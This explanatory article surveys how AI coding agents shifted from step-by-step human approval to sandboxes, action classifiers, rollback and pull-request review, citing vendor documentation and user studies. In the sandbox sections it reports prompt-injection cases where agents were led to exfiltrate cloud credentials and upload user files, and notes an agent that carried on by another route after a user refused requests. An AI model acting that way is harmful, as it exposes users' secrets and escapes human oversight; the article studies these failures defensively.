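# Sandboxes, Rollback and Pull-Request Review in Place of Step-by-Step Approval of AI Agents

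## What does it mean to approve each action of an AI agent, and what is replacing it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads its instructions, requests an action, receives the result and requests the next action, until it reports that the task is done. Each requested action is a tool call, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service. Because the model only produces text, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the calls and enforces the permissions the user has set. The main safeguard in early coding agents was per-action approval, in which the harness showed a permission prompt before a tool call that might do harm, and a person answered yes or no.

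Vendors moved away from step-by-step approval during 2025 and 2026. Their products now run the agent inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials it can reach), have a second model vet the riskier calls, keep a record of the run, and give a person the finished work to review. The person judges the agent's actions later than before, often after they have taken effect. The delay does little harm when someone can still reverse the action, but when nobody can, the person finds out too late to stop it.

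### A shop that charges twice

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for one order, and the owner tells an agent to fix it. The agent edits two files of the shop's code so that a second click on the "pay" button no longer produces a second charge. It installs a package, which is code that other programmers publish for reuse. It migrates the customer database (changes the structure of the live records) by adding a field that marks duplicate charges. It buys a subscription to a service that detects duplicate payments. It emails the affected customers to promise a refund. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal to add its code changes to the shop's software.

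Under per-action approval, the owner would see a prompt before nearly every one of these steps. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, launched with a rule of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or reach the network. The prompts outnumber the steps, because one step can take several tool calls. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, would stop for approval three times to fix one failing test: before running the tests, before editing the file and before rerunning the tests.

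### Diffs, pull requests and merging

The replacement follows a practice that programmers used long before agents. A software project is kept in a repository, a shared store of files that keeps their full history. Someone who wants to change the project usually works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version alone. The resulting diff lists the lines that the change adds and removes. For the shop, it would show the old payment code crossed out in two files, with the new code beside it.

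A pull request presents that diff to colleagues, who can read it, comment on it, ask for corrections or refuse it. Merging makes the change part of the main version. Deployment then puts the new version on the machines that customers use. Some companies deploy automatically within minutes of a merge and others wait for a scheduled release, so the time left to reconsider a merged change varies a lot.

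### One task from assignment to deployment

A background coding agent works unattended, usually on a remote machine, and returns a finished change for review. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software repositories, sells one called Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the agent handles a task from start to finish.

A task usually starts when a person assigns the agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a requested change. An automation can also launch the agent on a schedule or whenever somebody opens a new issue. The person who assigns the issue can ask for a plan first. The agent then writes no code until the person has approved the plan or sent it back with comments, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Intervening takes the least effort at this stage. If the shop's owner saw "email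 the affected customers" in a plan, they could just delete the line.

The agent then works in a temporary environment, where it can explore the code, change it and run automated tests. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes this environment as a sandbox with firewalled internet access. The agent works in one repository and on one branch at a time, and each session lasts at most 59 minutes, a limit that users cannot extend. A person can follow the agent's steps through logs and saved versions of the code, but the product is designed so that nobody has to.

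Once the agent has finished, the person can read the full diff on the branch before deciding whether to open a pull request. People who start the task from a chat program such as Slack don't get this step, because those integrations go straight to a pull request. Reviewers can comment on the pull request and have the agent revise it. The agent does not merge its own work; a person makes that decision, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

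Even this check can now be delegated to AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature, in public preview and off by default, that lets an administrator authorize an AI reviewer to approve pull requests. If a company turns it on without also requiring a human reviewer, AI models can both write and approve a change. Deployment is then the last point at which a person might stop the change, and correcting it afterwards means releasing another version.

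So the shop owner makes perhaps four larger decisions, about the plan, the diff, the merge and the release, instead of dozens of small ones. This looks like a good trade for the two edited files, since nothing on a branch affects customers until someone merges and deploys it. But if the agent holds the database password, a payment card and access to the mail system, the migration, the purchase and the emails take effect during the run, before anyone has opened the diff. Copilot's firewall and its restriction to one repository would probably stop most of this by default, but companies connect agents to other tools and data.

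### GoEX and the case for checking afterwards

*GOEX*, by Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early statement of the idea. It described a harness for agents that act on a user's files, databases and online accounts. The paper contrasted "pre-facto" validation, where a person checks a proposed action before it runs, with "post-facto" validation, where the person checks what the action produced. They argued for post-facto validation because people find it hard to predict what code will do by reading it, and much easier to look at a result. They wrote that it is better to judge a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe, but that with an audit report one may well prefer to check the process.

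When people check an agent's actions afterwards, a wrong action has already happened by the time anyone objects. The proposal offers two remedies, undo and damage confinement. Undo reverses the action. For actions that can't be undone, damage confinement limits the possible harm in advance, according to how much risk the user will accept. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still not give the agent access to a bank account.

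How undo works in GoEX depends on what the agent has touched:

- For files, the harness uses Git, the standard program for keeping the history of code, and returns to an earlier version.
- For databases, the user has a choice. The harness can hold the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user confirms it or cancels it, which guarantees a clean return but slows the system and can make other users wait. Or the language model writes an opposite operation, which the harness first tries out on a small imitation of the database. This scales better and guarantees less.
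- For web services, the harness looks for a matching reverse call in a table. If it finds none, the model proposes one, and the table records whether it worked, so that the model can be wrong "at most once" about each. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

Confinement was cruder. The harness searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message would not give the agent bank credentials. The generated code then ran in a container, a lightweight form of sandbox. Patil and colleagues did not think isolation was enough by itself, because users often want the agent to change their real system, and a container cannot show whether the outcome is the one they intended.

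The paper's opening example is a hard case for its proposal. A user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues concede that nobody can unsend an email once some time has passed, and their fallback is to let the agent read mail but not send it. That restricts the agent in advance, so post-facto validation itself offers no remedy for this error. Even in their example of a successful undo, deleting a Slack message, a colleague may have read the message first. The paper presents a design and gives no measurements of how often the generated undo actions work. For the shop, the design would cover the file edits well, and the migration if the transaction stayed open, but the purchase and the emails would mostly have to rely on confinement.

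### How the products changed

Anthropic took its first large step in October 2025, when *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that let Claude Code change files only inside the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Commands inside those limits needed fewer prompts, and Claude Code still had to ask the user before going outside them. The same announcement offered a cloud version that keeps the user's login credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, but that figure does not measure how many mistakes got through.

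Auto mode followed in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users could not start a large task and walk away when every file write and command prompted them for approval. In auto mode, a second model, called an action classifier, allows or blocks tool calls in the user's place. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Later review therefore replaces prior approval for the kind of action that is easiest to reverse.

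Auto mode then became the default within months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. An update of 22 October announced the same default for most other Claude apps on those plans from the following week. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations under a US health-privacy configuration. Users can still switch to manual approval.

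Other vendors made similar changes, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the person. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. It lets actions inside the sandbox run unreviewed and has a separate agent review requests to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and the run stopped to ask a person in only 3 cases.

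Cursor, which makes an agent-based code editor, described its sandbox in February 2026 and later added a classifier mode that is now the default for new users. About 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. GitHub describes a more cautious approach. In the assisted permissions that GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, a model approves only requests it classifies as clearly safe, and all others still go to the user. Google has added a sandbox for agent commands to Android Studio, its program for writing phone apps, which should reduce redundant prompts, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. Google's Antigravity command-line agent has an auto mode that approves edits and safe commands and requires the sandbox, according to a third-party guide from Agentpedia.

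### Why vendors want fewer interruptions

Vendors say they are making these changes for safety, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. They also have a commercial reason. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who have adopted auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, also written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. She quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at ten in the evening and found three pull requests when it stopped at five in the morning. According to Anthropic's summary of a conference talk, agents that run on their own remote machines account for more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally.

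These figures all come from companies that sell the products, so they warrant some caution. Longer runs also bring in more revenue, at least where the price depends on how much text a model processes, as it does for Copilot. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison behind the 25% figure, and keen users may both adopt new modes early and submit more work anyway. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes or the time colleagues spent reviewing them.

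Long runs began before auto mode. In an Anthropic usage study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so the overnight runs in customer stories were far from typical at the start of 2026.

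The customers in Vorwerck's article also kept some approvals. The Nuro engineer checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, goes back to verifying every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Under similar rules, the shop's agent could edit its two files without asking, but would need approval before the migration and again before the emails.

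## Did approving each action ever work?

An approval before the migration or the emails helps the shop's owner only if they notice when a request is wrong. The evidence that people notice is mixed. In 2013, browser users heeded most warnings about malicious websites. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2026, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts. Much of the difference seems to come from how many prompts people see and how few of those are important, though wording and setting also matter.

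### Warnings before there were agents

Before installing an app, Android phones used to show a permission screen listing what the app could access, such as contacts or text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. For the 2012 paper *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the list. Ten of the laboratory participants didn't know it existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

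Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when the list had made them cancel an installation, and Felt and colleagues called the system "neither a total success nor a complete failure". They suggested that this attentive minority could protect everyone else by complaining in app reviews. A developer answering an agent's prompt alone has no such warnings from other users.

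Browser warnings worked better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9% and 18%. But when the browser could not confirm a site's identity, users clicked through 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

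The malware and phishing warnings came from a list that was almost never wrong. The identity warnings often came from a mistake in a site's own setup. Going ahead was therefore often harmless, and some of that 70% was probably good judgment. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. Chrome users clicked through the most common identity error more often and faster than the others. Making a warning harder to dismiss had no obvious effect. Chrome users passed the malware warning more often than Firefox users did, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

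### Habituation and base rates

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that someone sees repeatedly, and it starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI scans to track brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure, according to a summary quoted in Schneier (2015), *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. In a related scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity also declined for images of ordinary software, but less steeply than for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

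*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, tested whether people make worse decisions after repeated warnings, which a scan can't show. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card, and quizzed them on these before the start. The students rejected 87% of such apps at first, but only 64% after three weeks. By then they had seen about 71 warnings each, fewer than five a day.

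Varying the warning's appearance helped. Rejections fell to 76% among students who saw varied designs, compared with 55% among those who always saw the same one. Attention also partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline.

These students had an advantage over users of coding agents, because about a third of their warnings were about risky apps. The share of a coding agent's prompts that are dangerous, called the base rate, is probably very low. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 199 times out of 200, and each approval lets the work continue. Someone who reads every prompt for ten seconds spends 33 minutes to find the one bad request. Approving by reflex is sensible by these measures, but the one bad request could delete a database.

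Habituation to everyday notifications may also make people pay less attention to rare security warnings, a possibility Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. With permission prompts, habituation hardly has to spread between kinds of message to affect dangerous requests, because they appear in the same box as harmless ones.

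### What users do at real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests are harmless. If 99% are, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but still takes the figure as a sign that many users approve without reading.

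The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests people do object when they see a whole piece of work described in words they understand. But they may not be reading plans more carefully, since a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, whereas few people have views on how an agent lists the files in a folder.

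Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So the realistic alternative to automatic review was often no review, since it was already rare for a person to check every prompt carefully.

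### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic had auto mode's classifier judge the same commands.

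The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were stopped by the classifier alone and 6 by the tester alone, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

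Together, the classifier and the testers catch 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked just 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16. Only six commands is weak evidence, but it looks as if the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding a human check behind this classifier would therefore help little if the person worked as these testers did.

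Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Habituation during the session also doesn't explain most of the failure, since even the testers who met the command early approved it about 83% of the time. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, not understood the commands, or not cared.

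The last possibility is a weakness of the design, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and their job was to get through a coding task. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt found that 33% of real Firefox users clicked through an identity warning. They note that in a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, which used an older version of Firefox, 80% of participants did so. The wording of the warning changed between versions, but 46% of the laboratory participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's 86% may be too high for similar reasons.

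Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Sampling error is a smaller concern because, with this many testers, it is only about two percentage points either way on the 13.6%.

Evidence from real work points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something at stake, but they had chosen their own mode, and people who expect risky work may prefer manual approval, so the difference may not be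 due to the prompts.

### An experiment in which people refused more often

Results were more favorable to human supervisors in a preregistered experiment, meaning its analysis was fixed in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

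One group of 34 people, who decided on every action, approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests they saw (40%). Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, but only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. Without the airport call, they still approved 32% of the unrequested purchases, deletions and disclosures.

Why did these people refuse 60% of bad requests when Anthropic's testers refused 14%? The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

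- **Wording.** Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money. The testers saw a command, from which they had to work out the effect.
- **Base rate.** Seven of Yan's 18 requests were overreach. The testers met one dangerous command among prompts for ordinary work.
- **Attention.** Supervision was the whole job in Yan's study, and participants had just answered eight questions about what they would permit. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The testers were trying to write software.
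- **Length.** Yan's participants were finished after 18 prompts, so they had little time to habituate.

Professional experience may even have made the testers more likely to approve bad actions, since Akhawe and Felt found signs that more technical users click through some warnings more often. But the difference in what counted as a mistake makes the gap more striking. A reasonable person might approve the airport call or the $12 travel insurance, while nobody had a good reason to approve Anthropic's dangerous commands.

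Set beside the earlier studies, the two results fall into a rough order:

| Study | Request | How often it was bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhawe and Felt | Visit a site on a malware list (Firefox) | Nearly always | 93% |
| Vance and colleagues | Install an app | About 1 in 3 | 87%, falling to 64% |
| Yan | Let an assistant take an everyday action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Let a coding agent run a command | One per session | 14% |

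In Yan's study, filtering out harmless requests saved people work but did not make them stricter, which suggests that the base rate of harmful requests does not fully explain why people approve them. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the necessary actions by itself and passed on the other ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching requests, even though these made up seven of the ten prompts they saw. Perhaps they assumed that any request the filter passed on deserved approval, but the study did not test that.

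### Rules that people write themselves

Yan was mainly interested in a third arrangement, in which 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This should avoid habituation, because people decide once, calmly and in advance.

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection of the three approaches. After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action, because participants mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreaching requests still came to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199 requests (67%). For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would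 have blocked no legitimate requests, since every private-information request in the simulated day was overreach, but participants could not know that when they wrote the rule.

The higher approval rate is harder to explain, and Yan does not identify a cause. Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to more permissive people. That can't fully explain the result, since the group also blocked less overreach when automatic refusals are included. Some participants also joined this group without random assignment, but the result was similar among those who were randomly assigned. All three groups reported feeling well in control, including the one whose assistant overreached most.

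### What developers say about their own habits

Yan's participants were laypeople in a simulation, whereas Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and then surveyed 115. About 48% of those who answered the questions on prompts said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in such surveys, and the volunteers probably cared about the subject more than most, so actual habits may be worse.

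The interviews show how developers become less careful. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike. Another said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and tested the result at the end.

In the survey, 77% of the developers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This may be a sensible way for a busy person to ration attention, but it works only if the dangerous request looks unusual. Many also relied on being able to recover. One interviewee kept backups and used Git to repair mistakes, and 82% of respondents were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment.

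Salerno and colleagues draw two lessons for prompt design. First, a prompt should show whether and how the user can reverse the action, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo. Second, vendors should not treat repeated approvals as a preference, because a tired user might approve deletions without paying attention, and the product would then treat those clicks as standing permission to delete.

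Refusing requests also has limits, because a refusal stops only one tool call and the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach. One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Better oversight or less of it?

Vendors conclude from these failures that software should make most of the decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue instead that people fail at prompts because developers designed agents around the agent's needs. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent through a fast stream of technical detail. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because users practice the underlying work less and less and lose the skill they need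 to spot errors.

The paper also raises a concern about training, because developers often treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they improve a model. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training may favor agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would weaken the next round of oversight. The paper does not present a case where this has happened.

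As remedies, it suggests that developers have users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, ask them at risky moments what assumption their approval depends on, and batch related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from a quick approval. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting errors would turn Anthropic's one-time experiment into a routine measurement, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

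One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorize while a longer plan is running. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired readers don't study explanations, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. They concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

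The older research supports part of this case. Design matters when users click through one browser's warnings 33% of the time and another's 70%, or when varying a warning's appearance keeps refusals at 76% rather than 55%. But the research gives less hope for simple friction, since an extra click did not deter Chrome's users, and even the varied warnings became less effective when people saw five a day. A developer who sees a hundred prompts a day would need something much stronger. Mitchell and colleagues present their remedies as proposals drawn from other fields, and have not tested the full set on people who supervise agents.

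In practice the two camps overlap more than their conclusions suggest. The paper's list includes batch review and fixed limits on what an agent may do alone, and vendors already sell both. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The camps disagree more sharply about timing. Mitchell and colleagues hold that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, so somebody has to watch the run as it happens. If they are right, the shop's owner gains less than it seems by replacing fifty prompts with one diff. Customers will have read their emails before the owner reviews the diff, and reviewing it takes the same attention that the owner ran out of while answering the prompts.

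## What does a sandbox confine, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox works without anyone paying attention during the run. Someone sets the limits in advance, and the computer applies them to every command, including those a tired person would have approved. A permission check evaluates a command's text before it starts. Anthropic's documentation explains that a sandbox restricts the command while it runs, so the limit holds even if the command does more than its name suggests.

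The difference matters when the shop's agent installs a package, because installing or building a package often runs a script that the package's author wrote. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine build command that pulls in a malicious package. A permission prompt would show only the build command, but the package's script reads the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, and edits the settings that load whenever the user opens a terminal.

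### File limits enforced by the operating system

The lightest sandboxes run on the user's own computer. The harness has the operating system start each command with limits on which files it can reach, and every program that the command starts inherits them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. Three mechanisms are common:

- **Seatbelt**, on macOS, applies a profile of permitted file and network access to a process and everything it starts.
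- **Bubblewrap**, on Linux, builds a restricted view of the files before the command starts. A folder outside that view does not exist as far as the command is concerned.
- **Landlock**, part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), lets a process give up access to files. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove them.

On Linux, products often add seccomp, which blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

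These limits protect everything outside the project from stray deletions and harmful scripts, but the agent can change nearly anything inside it. The main exceptions are files that other programs load or run automatically, such as editor settings and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs itself). Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all protect such files, because a command that edited them might get its own code run later outside the sandbox.

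The limits on reading are looser. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those files. Cursor also allows reading outside the project by default. Cursor's October 2026 update added a stricter setting that requires the user's approval first, according to *Run Modes*.

### Containers and virtual machines

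A container gives a program its own files, processes and network settings but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, which is why Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates it as the strongest separation. Code that took full control of the virtual machine would still face the limits the host enforces. But isolation software also has flaws, and capable models may find them.

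Either can hold the entire agent, including its shell commands, file tools and helper programs. The agent can't see files on the host unless someone mounts them, which makes them available inside. But a coding agent needs the project folder, usually with permission to change it, so it can still ruin the project.

Isolation has caused two practical problems for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that has access to a folder the user has chosen, and users can make that folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the machine, which made Cowork unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators now get event logs after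 the fact rather than live monitoring.

### Network limits

A sandbox can cut off the network or send all traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards connections only to approved destinations. Claude Code uses a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested server's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty.

Network limits mainly protect against data theft. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had little basis for flagging the instruction, because it came from the user. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by making the credentials unreadable or by blocking the upload.

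File and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to remove its own network limits.

A list of approved servers is also a coarse filter. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can restrict which servers a command contacts but not what the command does there. An outside party reported a leak of this kind in Cowork to Anthropic. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic fixed this case by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats approving a domain as allowing every function the domain offers, which seems the right way to read any such list.

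### Credentials kept outside

A script running in a sandbox can't steal an access token that is kept outside it. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the real GitHub token, and the agent gets a limited substitute. Anthropic says that when the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy attaches the real token only after checking that the code is going to the configured branch.

Local products have a similar feature called masking. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the real value on requests to chosen servers. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the Copilot command-line agent does this automatically for Git credentials when its sandbox is on.

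Codex's cloud version runs in two phases. The setup phase installs the packages the user has specified, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This keeps the secrets from an agent that has read malicious instructions. It does less against a malicious package installed during setup, whose script would run with access to both the secrets and the network.

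Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that can use the shop's database account through a proxy can delete customer records without seeing the password.

### One package, three settings

Suppose the agent works on the shop owner's laptop. The project folder contains a file with the database password, and the owner's SSH key is elsewhere on the disk. The package that the agent installs has a harmful install script. What the script could do depends on the sandbox:

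| Setting | Read | Change | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Every file the owner can open, including the password and the SSH key | Every file the owner can change, including terminal settings | Anything it has read, to any server |
| Files restricted, network open | The project, including the password; under Claude Code's or Cursor's default, the SSH key too | Most of the project and temporary files | Anything it has read, to any server |
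| Files and network restricted | The same as with the network open | The same as with the network open | Only to approved servers, such as the package registry |

Without a sandbox, the owner would have trouble finding out what the script had changed, and might have to reinstall the laptop's software to be sure. File limits reduce that cleanup to one folder, which Git can mostly restore.

With an open network, though, the worst harm would be outside the laptop. The script could send the password to someone else, or use it to log in to the customer database if the database accepts outside connections. The owner can change the password but can't take back customer records that someone has already copied.

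Restricting both closes most of that route, but the installation needs the package registry, so the owner has to leave at least one server open. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data out. The script could also add harmful code to the shop's own files. If the owner merges and deploys that code, it will run on the shop's servers, outside the agent's sandbox.

### What current products turn on

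The main products start from very different points. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses. They list Codex's and Cursor's sandboxes as on by default, with a fallback that offers to rerun a failed command outside. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Copilot in the VS Code editor have sandboxes that users must turn on, and the open-source OpenCode has none. Vendors' own documentation adds the network defaults, and the code editor Zed makes a useful comparison:

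| Product | Sandbox for commands | Network inside it | If the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Closed until a person or classifier approves a server | The agent may ask to rerun it outside |
| Codex | On | Closed | The agent asks the user, or a reviewing agent, for more access |
| Cursor, default mode | On | Open to a built-in list of package registries and code hosts | A classifier reviews a rerun outside |
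| Copilot command line | Off | Open | A prompt offers a rerun with broader access |
| Zed | On | Closed | The agent asks for specific extra access |

Claude Code's sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84% inside Anthropic, protects only users who switch it on. A new session in auto mode relies on the classifier to keep commands from doing damage. If the sandbox is switched on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has changed that default. GitHub's Copilot app refuses to run a command when its sandbox can't start.

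With its standard settings, Copilot's sandbox is close to the middle row of the package example. It allows outbound connections and lets commands read the configuration of developer tools, including the tokens that package managers store. GitHub allows this so that installations and builds work.

A sandbox's fallbacks matter as much as its defaults, because some tools can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If a package installation fails because it can't reach the registry, the script needs access to only one more server. Rerunning it outside the sandbox gives it the whole network and the owner's files, which leaves the shop as exposed as in the "no sandbox" row. Zed avoids some of this by requesting specific access. Claude Code can also allow access to a single server while the command stays in the sandbox. Administrators can switch off reruns in Claude Code and Copilot, and OpenAI's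 configuration for its own staff requires Codex to stay in the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

### Tools the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It does not cover the agent's own tools for reading and editing files or fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, and MCP servers are programs that connect the agent to other services, such as a database or a mail account.

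If the shop's agent sends mail through an MCP server, it could email every customer even with the sandbox on and no network domains approved. Anthropic therefore considers the command sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work. It offers a separate program, still in preview, that puts all of Claude Code behind the same kind of boundary.

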